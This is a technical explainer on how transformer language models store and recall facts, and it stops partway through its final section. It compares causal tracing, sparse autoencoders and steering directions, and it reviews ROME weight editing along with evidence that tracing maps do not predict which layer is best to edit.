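# Where facts, reasoning and procedures sit inside transformer language models: causal tracing, sparse features and residual-stream directions compared

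## What it means for a transformer to hold knowledge in a place

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. The trained network can complete true sentences about geography, add numbers and translate, although nobody entered a list of facts or rules. For example, given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, continues with "Seattle".

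Something in those numbers must link the tower to the city. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks, has three main ways of looking for it. In causal tracing, researchers restore internal states in a damaged run of the model and check whether the answer comes back. Sparse autoencoders break internal states into a few components from a large learned list. In representation engineering, researchers look for a single direction in the model's internal space that tracks or controls a property. All three lead to claims that some piece of knowledge is "in" some part of the model. The meaning of such a claim depends on how a transformer works and on which sense of "in" the evidence supports.

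### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first looks up a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand or more numbers, for each token of the input. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each made up of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer). The attention heads move information between token positions. For each token, a head scores that token and all earlier ones for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and copies in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The MLP processes each position separately.

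Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write for a given token position as:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and m(l) is the output of its MLP. The running vector h is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the view of it as a channel through which all the components communicate. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

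Writing the equation out for every layer shows that the final vector is the starting vector plus everything that any head or MLP layer has added along the way. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the resulting proposition that the residual stream is the only channel by which components communicate across layers and positions, which is why so many experiments intervene on it. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can also ask how much one component contributed to an answer. The equation leaves out some detail, mainly the rescaling of vectors between steps. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream with the same running sum, while noting that newer models such as Llama handle word order inside the attention heads and often add a gate to the MLP layer.

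A transformer computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. The model computes activations from a particular prompt and discards them when the computation ends. The link between the Space Needle and Seattle must be in the weights in some form, because it persists while the model processes text about something else. It appears in the activations only when a prompt makes it relevant. Causal tracing, sparse autoencoders and representation engineering all work primarily on activations, so using any of them to locate a fact in the weights requires a further argument.

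### The MLP layer as a memory

Most of the weights belong to the MLP layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, count 8d² parameters in a typical MLP layer against 4d² in the attention part, where d is the length of the residual-stream vector. They also proposed a way to read those parameters. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer computes

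MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …

where x is the incoming vector. Each k is a *key*, and the product x·k measures how well the input matches it. The function f, in the simplest case, turns negative matches into zero. Each v is a *value*, a vector that the layer adds to its output in proportion to the match. One key with its value makes up one neuron. The layer thus behaves rather like a lookup table in which many entries can answer at once, each more or less loudly.

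To see what the entries held, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled ten keys from each layer, and retrieved the 25 text fragments that best matched each key. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the fragments and found at least one for every key. The patterns covered between 65 and 80 percent of the fragments. Those in the lower layers were mostly shallow, and one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". Patterns in the higher layers had more to do with meaning. For example, a key in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows.

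The values gave a weaker result. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of next tokens and compared its top choice with the token that really followed the key's best-matching fragment. Agreement was near zero through layer 10 and then rose to about 3.5 percent, which is far above chance (0.0004 percent) but still means that the great majority of neurons failed the test. Single entries also did not usually determine a layer's prediction. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 entries in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every one of its entries. The key-value picture is therefore a plausible account of how an MLP layer could store associations, but it does not imply that each fact has its own neuron. A key may also respond to a simple text pattern, such as text ending in "substitutes", rather than to anything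 like a fact about the world.

### More properties than neurons

Another reason to doubt that single neurons are the right places to look is that many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation called superposition, in which a network can represent more properties than it has neurons by giving the properties overlapping directions.

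*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show how storing three properties in two dimensions can succeed and how it can fail. Three arrows of equal length point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock on a clock face, and each stands for one of the properties A, B and C. The network stores a set of properties by adding their arrows. To read one back, it measures how far the sum points along that property's arrow and sets negative readings to zero.

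| Properties present, each at strength 1 | Raw readings for A, B, C | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A property present alone can be read back perfectly, but when two are present, each comes back at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the result is identical to an empty clock. The scheme therefore works well only when properties are *sparse*, meaning rarely present together. Elhage and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained small networks to store five properties in two dimensions. When all five were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more properties,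 because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular directions lie at an angle to the neurons, each neuron responds to both properties even though the directions don't overlap. Either way, knowledge that looks spread across hundreds of neurons may be compact when described as a direction.

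It is unclear how much better the alternatives to neurons are. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared MLP neurons with the components that sparse autoencoders learn. One test measured how accurately simple classifiers could detect properties such as sentiment from each. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy was 0.876 for the neurons and 0.879 for the autoencoder. But neurons from a model with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 0.837, so the similar results may reflect an insensitive test as much as good neurons.

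### Facts, reasoning and procedures

What counts as finding knowledge also depends on how the model has to use it. *Factual knowledge* is an association between a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The model has to produce the object from the other two and can't work it out from information in the prompt. *Reasoning* means deriving an answer by combining or transforming information in intermediate steps. *Procedural knowledge* is knowing how to carry out a task or apply a rule to new inputs, such as adding two numbers or making a noun plural.

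Most tasks mix facts, reasoning and procedures. "How many hours are there in three weeks?" calls for two facts (seven days in a week, 24 hours in a day), a procedure for multiplying, and enough reasoning to feed the result of one step into the next. But a model that has met the question often enough might just recall "504", so the right answer alone doesn't show whether the model calculated it or remembered it. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss an example of this known as grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples and then abruptly begins to solve new ones. They argue that large models contain memorised fragments, rough shortcuts and general rules side by side. A search for a single place where a model does arithmetic could find all three.

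### What each method finds

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on one input, saves its activations, then runs it on another input while overwriting some activations with the saved ones, and observes how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In Meng and colleagues' version, the experimenter adds random noise to the subject of the sentence in the second run, then restores one saved state at a time. The method locates a *site*, meaning a layer at a token position. The results form a heat map of tokens against layers, brightest where restoration does most to bring back the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in models with up to six billion parameters, that changing how the input is damaged or how the output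 is measured can change the conclusion.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It locates *features*, which are dictionary entries that each consist of a direction and a rule for when it is active. For each token, the SAE produces a short list of active features and their strengths. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. The dictionaries in the comparison by Ye and colleagues had roughly 16,000 and 32,000 entries. These features are estimates, and may not match one for one the properties that a network really represents, in the sense of the clock-face example.

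In representation engineering, researchers first choose a property. They collect examples that differ in that property, such as true and false statements, and compute a *direction* from the difference in their activations. The idea is older than transformers. With word vectors, subtracting "man" from "woman" gives a rough direction for gender. Researchers can score any new input by how far its activation points along the direction computed from the examples. They can also steer the model by adding the direction to the residual stream or removing it, to find out whether the output changes to match.

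### Readable, causal and editable

A site, a feature and a direction can each support three different claims about where knowledge is.

*Representational localisation* is the claim that one can read the knowledge from a small part of the model. The evidence is a readout, often from a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations), that works on held-out examples and beats suitable controls. This shows only that the information is available in that part. Showing that it is concentrated there also requires the readout to do better than readouts from other parts of similar size.

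*Causal localisation* is the claim that intervening on a small part of a model changes how the model uses the knowledge. The evidence is an experiment such as patching or steering, with a check that the intervention hasn't just broken the model. Getting the answer back by restoring a state suggests that the state is sufficient in that setting, while losing the answer when the state is removed suggests that it is necessary.

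*Editable localisation* is the claim that changing a small region of the weights is enough to rewrite the knowledge. The new answer should persist when someone rephrases the question, unrelated knowledge should stay intact, and an equally large change elsewhere should work less well.

None of the three guarantees another. An activation can contain information that no later component uses, so a probe can detect it but intervening on it has no effect. Two sites can carry the same information, so removing either one leaves the answer intact. Restoring the residual stream at a middle layer can recover an answer that an earlier layer's weights supplied, because the stream carries everything written so far. Later layers add to the same sum, so an edit in one layer can mask a fact that another layer still holds. Shi and colleagues make a similar point with a finer scale of six claims about a feature,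 from "some decoder can detect it" to a full explanation that predicts new results, and warn that the levels do not form a chain of logical implications.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature that researchers at Anthropic reported in the model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of the bridge. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, which rules out a general "bridge" or "landmark" feature. This pattern is evidence of representational localisation. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature can therefore causally affect the output, but a value so far outside the normal range is weaker evidence of what the feature does in an ordinary conversation.

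However, the steering did not change any weights. To show that the bridge's location can be edited in one MLP layer, for example, a researcher would have to change that layer's weights so that the model places the bridge in another city. The researcher would also have to check that rephrased questions get the new answer and that the model still places the Brooklyn Bridge in New York, and then try the same edit in other layers.

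## Tracing one fact through the network: the Space Needle and Seattle

When a language model continues "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", much of what its layers add to the residual stream concerns grammar or is unrelated to the tower. Meng and colleagues designed causal tracing to identify the states that matter for the fact.

### Three runs of the model

In the *clean run*, the experimenter runs the model on the sentence and saves all the activations. In the *corrupted run*, the experimenter uses the same sentence but adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before they reach the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, which is usually enough to make the model stop predicting the correct answer. The words after the subject are unchanged, so the model still has the question but very little information about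 which building it concerns. In the *restored run*, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but restores the saved clean state at one token and layer, and the later layers compute from it.

If P is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, two subtractions summarise the runs:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for the Space Needle. The model splits the subject into the tokens "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring the state at "le" in some middle layer raised the probability to 0.462 (an invented value), that state's indirect effect would be 0.461, half of the total. Repeating the calculation for every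 token and layer produces the values in the heat map.

The indirect effects don't have to add up to the total effect. The residual stream at layer 16 contains nearly everything that was in it at layer 15, so restoring either state may recover the same half of the total effect. Restoring the last token's state at the last layer always recovers all of it, because the model computes its prediction from that vector.

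### Averages over a thousand facts

Meng and colleagues ran the procedure on 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The right answer's probability averaged 27.0 percent in the clean runs and 8.47 percent in the corrupted ones, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

The heat map had two bright areas. One was, as expected, at the last token of the prompt in the late layers, where the model is about to produce its answer. The other was at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

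The early site is at "le", the last token of the tower's name. Attention only reaches backwards, so this is the first token at which the model can have the whole name. Whatever the model retrieves about the tower there can't depend on whether the prompt continues with "is in the city of" or something else.

To find the components responsible, the researchers restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. The researchers restored ten neighbouring layers at once because restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer did almost nothing. The evidence therefore points to a band of MLP layers. The band with the largest effect was centred on layer 17, but this doesn't show that layer 17 itself holds the facts.

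Individual facts also vary a good deal from the averages. For a sentence about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and the last words of the name hardly mattered. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the word "Electric" wasn't needed either. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, many had their peak in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the layers 4–9 that researchers had chosen to edit based on the averages.

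### Severing the MLP layers

Restoring a clean state in a low layer could help because the state already contains the answer, or it might contain only an undamaged version of the name, from which later MLP layers retrieve the answer. Meng and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by restoring a state while holding the MLP outputs at the same token at their corrupted values, so that the MLP layers could not respond to the clean state.

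With the MLP layers severed in this way, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Somewhere in between, the MLP layers seem to turn a name into information about the thing named. The researchers saw no similar gap when they severed the attention layers, which suggests that the gap isn't just interference from the frozen outputs. Those outputs come from a noisy input, so they may add misleading information, and restoring a lower layer leaves more of them above it. Severing the attention layers should cause the same kind of interference.

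From these results they hypothesised that each middle MLP layer takes in an encoding of the subject and adds some memorised properties, which accumulate in the residual stream at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact. They tested the idea by rewriting facts in the weights of a single layer (rank-one model editing), but Hase and colleagues later found that a fact's trace is almost no help in predicting which layer is best to edit.

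### Following the information to the answer

Tracing identifies states that can restore an answer, but it doesn't show how the information travels from "le" to the end of the sentence. Only attention moves information between positions, so in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set the attention weight between chosen positions to zero over several neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. In the Space Needle sentence, this could mean preventing the final "of" from receiving anything from the four subject tokens in layers 20 to 28.

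The experiment used about 1,200 queries each on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Cutting the last token off from the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Cutting it off from the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and about the subject afterwards. That order held even when the relation came before the subject in the sentence.

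Geva and colleagues next examined what the subject's last token contained by the time the model used it. They applied the model's final conversion step to the intermediate state to rank vocabulary tokens, then counted how many of the top 50, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The researchers call this build-up of related information *subject enrichment*. Setting the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero at this position reduced the share by about 88 percent, compared with less than 30 percent for attention layers.

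The measure is loose, however. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contained "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Some of what the measure counts as enrichment may be vague association. Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that converting intermediate states into tokens only approximates their content, especially in early layers.

The enriched subject state holds many properties, and the model must still select one. In 68.2 percent of the queries to GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer wrote an update to the last position that ranked the model's eventual answer first. MLP layers did so in 31.3 percent. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked token. In the Space Needle sentence, the last token's state would encode something like "a city is needed here", and attention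 heads would use it to extract "Seattle" from everything the model had retrieved about the tower.

This account places part of the storage outside the middle MLP layers. Enrichment relied heavily on early MLP layers, and attention weights seemed to hold facts too. In 30.2 percent of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, the researchers found an attention head whose weights alone mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Recalling a tower's location could depend on both an MLP layer that retrieves facts about it and a head that turns those facts into a city name.

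### Several contributions to one answer

Extraction is less selective than this description suggests. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) used the additive structure of the residual stream to study recall in the open model Pythia-2.8b. They measured how much each component adds to each possible next token's *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. They also split each attention head's contribution by the tokens it had copied information from.

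They found four kinds of contribution, all at the last token of the prompt:

- *Subject heads* copy mainly from the subject and promote its properties, sometimes regardless of the question. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still promoted "basketball".
- *Relation heads* copy mainly from the relation and promote many plausible answers, such as a range of countries, whoever the subject is.
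- *Mixed heads* do both.
- MLP layers promote many answers that fit the relation, with no preference for the correct one.

Two kinds of contribution can together determine the answer even if neither does so alone. The invented logits below show how this could happen in the Space Needle sentence if the model had only five candidates to choose from.

| Candidate | Added by subject heads | Added by relation heads | Sum |
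|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Washington | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| tower | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Paris | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| London | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The model turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With the subject heads alone, "Seattle" would tie with "Washington" and "tower" at 32 percent. With the relation heads alone, it would tie with "Paris" and "London", also at 32 percent. Together, the two sets of heads give it 83 percent. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models tend to add separate contributions in this way because several shallow circuits are easier to learn than one that has to combine subject and relation exactly.

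A causal tracing map can be nearly blank at components the model needs to give the right answer. Noise on the subject has little effect on a head that responds only to "is in the city of", so the head makes nearly the same contribution in the corrupted and restored runs, and subtracting one run from the other removes it. The map covers the part of recall that depends on the subject, and seeing the rest would require corrupting the relation.

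The work also suggests an explanation for the *reversal curse*, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". If an MLP layer enriches the tokens of "Space Needle" and a head then extracts "Seattle", that route does not lead from "Seattle" back to the tower, so training on a sentence that links the two would strengthen only one direction. Chughtai and colleagues describe their evidence for this explanation as indirect. Their prompts were few and handwritten, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, although it usually came first.

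### Reading the lookup neuron by neuron

A full account of the heads would still not explain the first step, in which the early MLP layers get from a name to its properties. In 2023, a group of interpretability researchers spent the equivalent of more than six months of full-time work on this question, again in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They chose the task of recalling whether each of 1,500 athletes played baseball, basketball or American football. A name gives little clue to the sport, so the model must have memorised the pairs.

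The researchers first simplified the problem a great deal. For an athlete whose name has two tokens, the first two attention layers bring the first name to the position of the surname, and MLP layers 2 to 6 then process the combination. After that, a linear classifier can read the sport from the residual stream. When the researchers removed most of the rest of the early network, these five MLP layers still yielded the right sport for 86 percent of the athletes in a filtered set.

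They then tried to explain how those five layers work, and mostly failed. One idea was that individual neurons detect a combination, such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan", and write the sport directly. But the neurons that wrote the sport already received inputs specific to the full name, so earlier neurons must have done part of the combining. Another idea was that the first few layers give each name an arbitrary code, unrelated to any sport, which later layers look up. If so, a classifier trained on some athletes should do no better than chance on new ones until the lookup begins. Instead, its accuracy improved steadily through the layers that were supposed to produce the codes.

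The researchers could not assign the lookup to particular neurons or even to a single layer. Recall broke down when they cut the connections between the five layers, so the layers were not simply storing redundant copies of the same lookup table. This result fits poorly with the conjecture that middle layers are interchangeable, although it covers only one narrow task in one model.

The researchers concluded that memorised facts may offer little to interpret. A procedure such as addition has intermediate quantities that one can look for inside the network. But one athlete's sport is almost no help in predicting another's, so nothing in training pushes the network to arrange these facts in an orderly way. The study was limited by its use of only 1,500 facts, which is few compared with the roughly 10,000 neurons in each layer. The researchers advised treating the early MLP layers as a black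 box and studying the representation they produce, where directions for properties such as "plays basketball" are much easier to find.

### How the design of the experiment changes the map

All the tracing figures for GPT-2 XL come from one experimental design. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* varied three parts of that design.

The first was how the subject was corrupted. An experimenter can replace it with a similar subject of the same length in tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", instead of adding noise. On 145 such pairs, GPT-2 XL no longer showed a clear peak around layer 16. Across different settings, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

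The peak may be weaker after a swap simply because both landmarks are buildings in cities. A swap leaves that shared information in place, so the map can show only what distinguishes the two. Noise destroys the shared information as well, and restoring it may account for some of the effect. But noise also produces inputs unlike any in training, and the researchers had evidence that these disturb the network more broadly. When GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people received a gift, certain heads normally attend to the recipient's name. After a swap they attended to the other name in the same way, as expected, but after noise they divided their attention between the two. Noise doesn't always exaggerate localisation, since swapping gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic problems in GPT-J.

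The results also depend on the measure. Besides the probability of the answer, researchers often use the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". The table gives the total patching effect at the subject's last token divided by the total effect at the tokens in the middle of the subject.

| Form of corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
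|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The original work added noise and measured probability, and the last subject token had the largest effect. When the measure is logit difference instead, with the same noise, the middle tokens have the larger effect. The claim that recall happens at the very end of the subject is therefore less secure than it looks in the heat maps.

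Measuring probability can also miss components that push against the right answer when the corruption is very effective. In the Space Needle example, the corrupted probability of "Seattle" is 0.001, so restoring such a component could lower it by at most 0.001, which is too little to notice. The logit difference can reveal the component because logits have no lower bound.

The third factor was the number of layers restored together. When the researchers restored several MLP layers at once, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one by one. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, or restoring a whole block may keep damaged information from getting back in between them. Either way, a high peak from restoring a ten-layer window should be attributed to the window as a whole, not to any single layer. The researchers recommended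 swapping subjects where possible, preferring the logit difference, and trying single layers first.

Removing components creates a different problem, because later components may compensate for the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair* or the hydra effect. Suppose that one head adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle", and that a later head adds 2 only if the first is missing (these numbers are also invented). Deleting the first head then lowers the logit by only 1, a third of the head's normal contribution. Attention blocking and zeroing layers can both understate importance in this way. Causal tracing can make a different error when components are redundant, because restoring either of two states may bring the answer back even though the model could do without one of them. A careful study would therefore test components both by restoring them and by removing them.

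### Tracing newer models

Most of these results come from models that were already old when researchers studied them. Newer models show the same broad route, though the components involved differ. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching, and found the same two sites in every language model tested: the early layers at the named entity's tokens, and the middle-to-late layers at the last token. Both MLP and attention layers mattered at each site, so their roles were less clearly divided than in GPT-2 XL.

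Causal tracing gave a similar result for questions with several correct answers. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), MLP layers dominated early in the network at the subject, attention peaked in the middle layers at the last token, and MLP layers became important again late in the network at that last token. When the model had already listed some answers, attention in the deeper layers promoted new ones and suppressed those already given, so the final steps of recall include keeping track of earlier answers, which a single-answer prompt can't reveal.

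The MLP layers may not play this role in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In the Qwen-based models, restoring early attention layers had a larger effect than in GPT-style models, and attention contributed more to recall than the MLP layers did. In 2022, Meng and colleagues had already noticed that early attention at the last subject token was more prominent in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2. Tracing measures activations, so a strong effect in early attention doesn't prove that the attention weights store the fact. Those heads may only be combining the tokens of the subject's name, which a later component then uses to look up the fact.

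Models that accept images provide a further test of the early site. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *Too Late to Recall* found the same two sites whether the entity appeared as text or as a picture. Three LLaVA models, each made by adding an image encoder to an existing language model, did not use early MLP layers at the entity's tokens to recall facts about it, although the original language models did. The researchers suspected that recall broke down in these layers, and tested this by copying the MLP outputs from the text-only model into the early layers of the LLaVA model. If they are right, a model can have a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it, because the entity's identity isn't available at the layers that would look it up.

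## Changing a stored fact: does tracing show where to edit?

If the middle MLP layers supply the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, a researcher should be able to make the model place the tower in Paris by changing the weights of one such layer. Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to do this and so test their interpretation of the tracing results. The edits mostly worked, but later experiments suggest that this success doesn't confirm the interpretation.

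### Writing a new entry into a matrix

ROME changes an MLP layer's output matrix W, which maps the layer's neuron activations to the vector the layer adds to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues had treated each neuron as one memory entry. Meng and colleagues instead treated all the layer's activations together as a single key k, and the output that k should produce as the value v. On this view, W is a *linear associative memory*, a matrix for which Wk approximates v for every stored pair (k, v).

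Adding a pair means finding a new matrix that sends k exactly to v while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and it has an exact solution:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The difference v − Wk is the gap between the output the researcher wants and the one the layer gives now. The matrix C summarises which keys the layer usually receives, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

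Suppose a layer has only two neurons, W and C are both the identity matrix, and the researcher wants the key (0.6, 0.8) to give the value (1, 0). Before the edit, Wk is (0.6, 0.8), so the error is (0.4, −0.8). The denominator is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so Λ equals the error. Multiplying Λ by the row (0.6, 0.8) and adding the result to the identity gives a new matrix with rows (1.24, 0.32) and (−0.48, 0.36).

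| Key | Overlap with the edited key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (1.24, −0.48) |

The edit does not change the output for the perpendicular key. The key (1, 0) overlaps with the edited one by 0.6, so its output moves by 0.6 times the error, which is an unintended side effect. The matrix C limits this effect for the most common keys. If keys along the first axis were more common, so that C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the same edit would move the output for (1, 0) by only about (0.08, −0.16), but it would move the output for the rarer key (0, 1) further.

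Before changing the weights of a real model, the experimenter has to find k and v. For the key, Meng and colleagues put the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averaged the neuron activations at the name's last token. For the value, they searched numerically for a vector that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalised any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model would still treat the Space Needle as a tower. The search for v runs through all the later layers, so it finds a vector that those layers will turn into "Paris". This vector may have little to do with how the model originally stored "Seattle".

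On a set of 10,000 factual statements, GPT-2 XL gave the target answer 99.8 percent of the time after ROME edits, compared with 22.2 percent before. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6 percent, so this result alone is weak evidence for ROME. ROME's advantage showed on CounterFact, a harder collection of false statements that Meng and colleagues compiled. Its edits carried over to rephrased prompts and mostly left facts about other subjects unchanged, while rival methods did well on only one of these two measures.

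### Edit success compared with the tracing map

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit from tracing results averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing also predicts how well an edit works for an individual fact. If it does, an edit at layer 6 should work better for a fact whose trace is strong at layer 6 than for one whose trace peaks elsewhere.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. For example, raising "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.90 would score 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly less well where the tracing effect was stronger. At most other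 layers, the correlation was close to zero. The researchers then used regressions to estimate how much of the variation in rewrite score was explained by the edited layer and how much by the tracing effect.

| Information used to predict the score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer the researchers edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the fact's own trace adds 0.1 percentage points.

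ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variance behind the 94.7 percent figure probably comes from the contrast between one bad layer and eight good ones. That left tracing little to explain. But the finding doesn't depend on these near-perfect scores. Across all the editing methods and tasks that Hase and colleagues tried, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, yet it still added at most 3.2 points. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset and for other measures of success, including performance on paraphrases.

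Tracing may be a poor guide to editing with ROME because the two have different goals. Tracing looks for states that restore a true answer when noise is added to the subject, whereas ROME installs a false answer for a clean subject. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four editing tasks that are closer to tracing. In Fact Erasure, they lowered the probability of the true answer, and in Fact Amplification they raised it. In Tracing Reversal, they trained the model to give, for the clean subject, the answer it had given under noise. In Fact Forcing, they edited the weights so that the model would produce the true answer even with noise on the subject, which matches the tracing experiment almost exactly. Fact Forcing by fine-tuning produced the clearest positive relationship between tracing results and editing success, but tracing still explained only about 3 percent of the variance in editing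 success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

These results refute the idea that a fact's tracing map shows which MLP layer to edit. They also undermine the inference that a fact is stored wherever an edit succeeds, because edits succeeded at layers where tracing found little. They don't show that tracing is wrong about activations. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average when the experimenter optimises the value at that token rather than another. Their evidence covers short English prompts and models of up to six billion parameters.

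Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A large enough addition in one layer can override what five or ten others have contributed. This is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured about the middle layers. If it is right, researchers can't infer from a successful edit which layer held the old fact. Hase and colleagues found their hypothesis puzzling, because earlier work had shown that swapping layers badly damages a transformer. Meng and colleagues had cited a different study, which found that layers could be swapped with little effect.

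### Edits at random sites

A similar problem arises with attention heads. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. Truthfulness is a general tendency in the model's answers rather than a single fact, but the logic of the inference is the same. Earlier researchers had used probes to find the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed direction to each head's output.

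At first, Wang and Veitch's control experiment supported localisation. They repeated the intervention on 16 random sets of 16 heads, and intervening on the heads chosen by probes worked far better. However, they had computed the added directions from the same activations they used to pick the heads. A head with poor probe accuracy would therefore receive a poor direction, and the intervention might fail for that reason alone.

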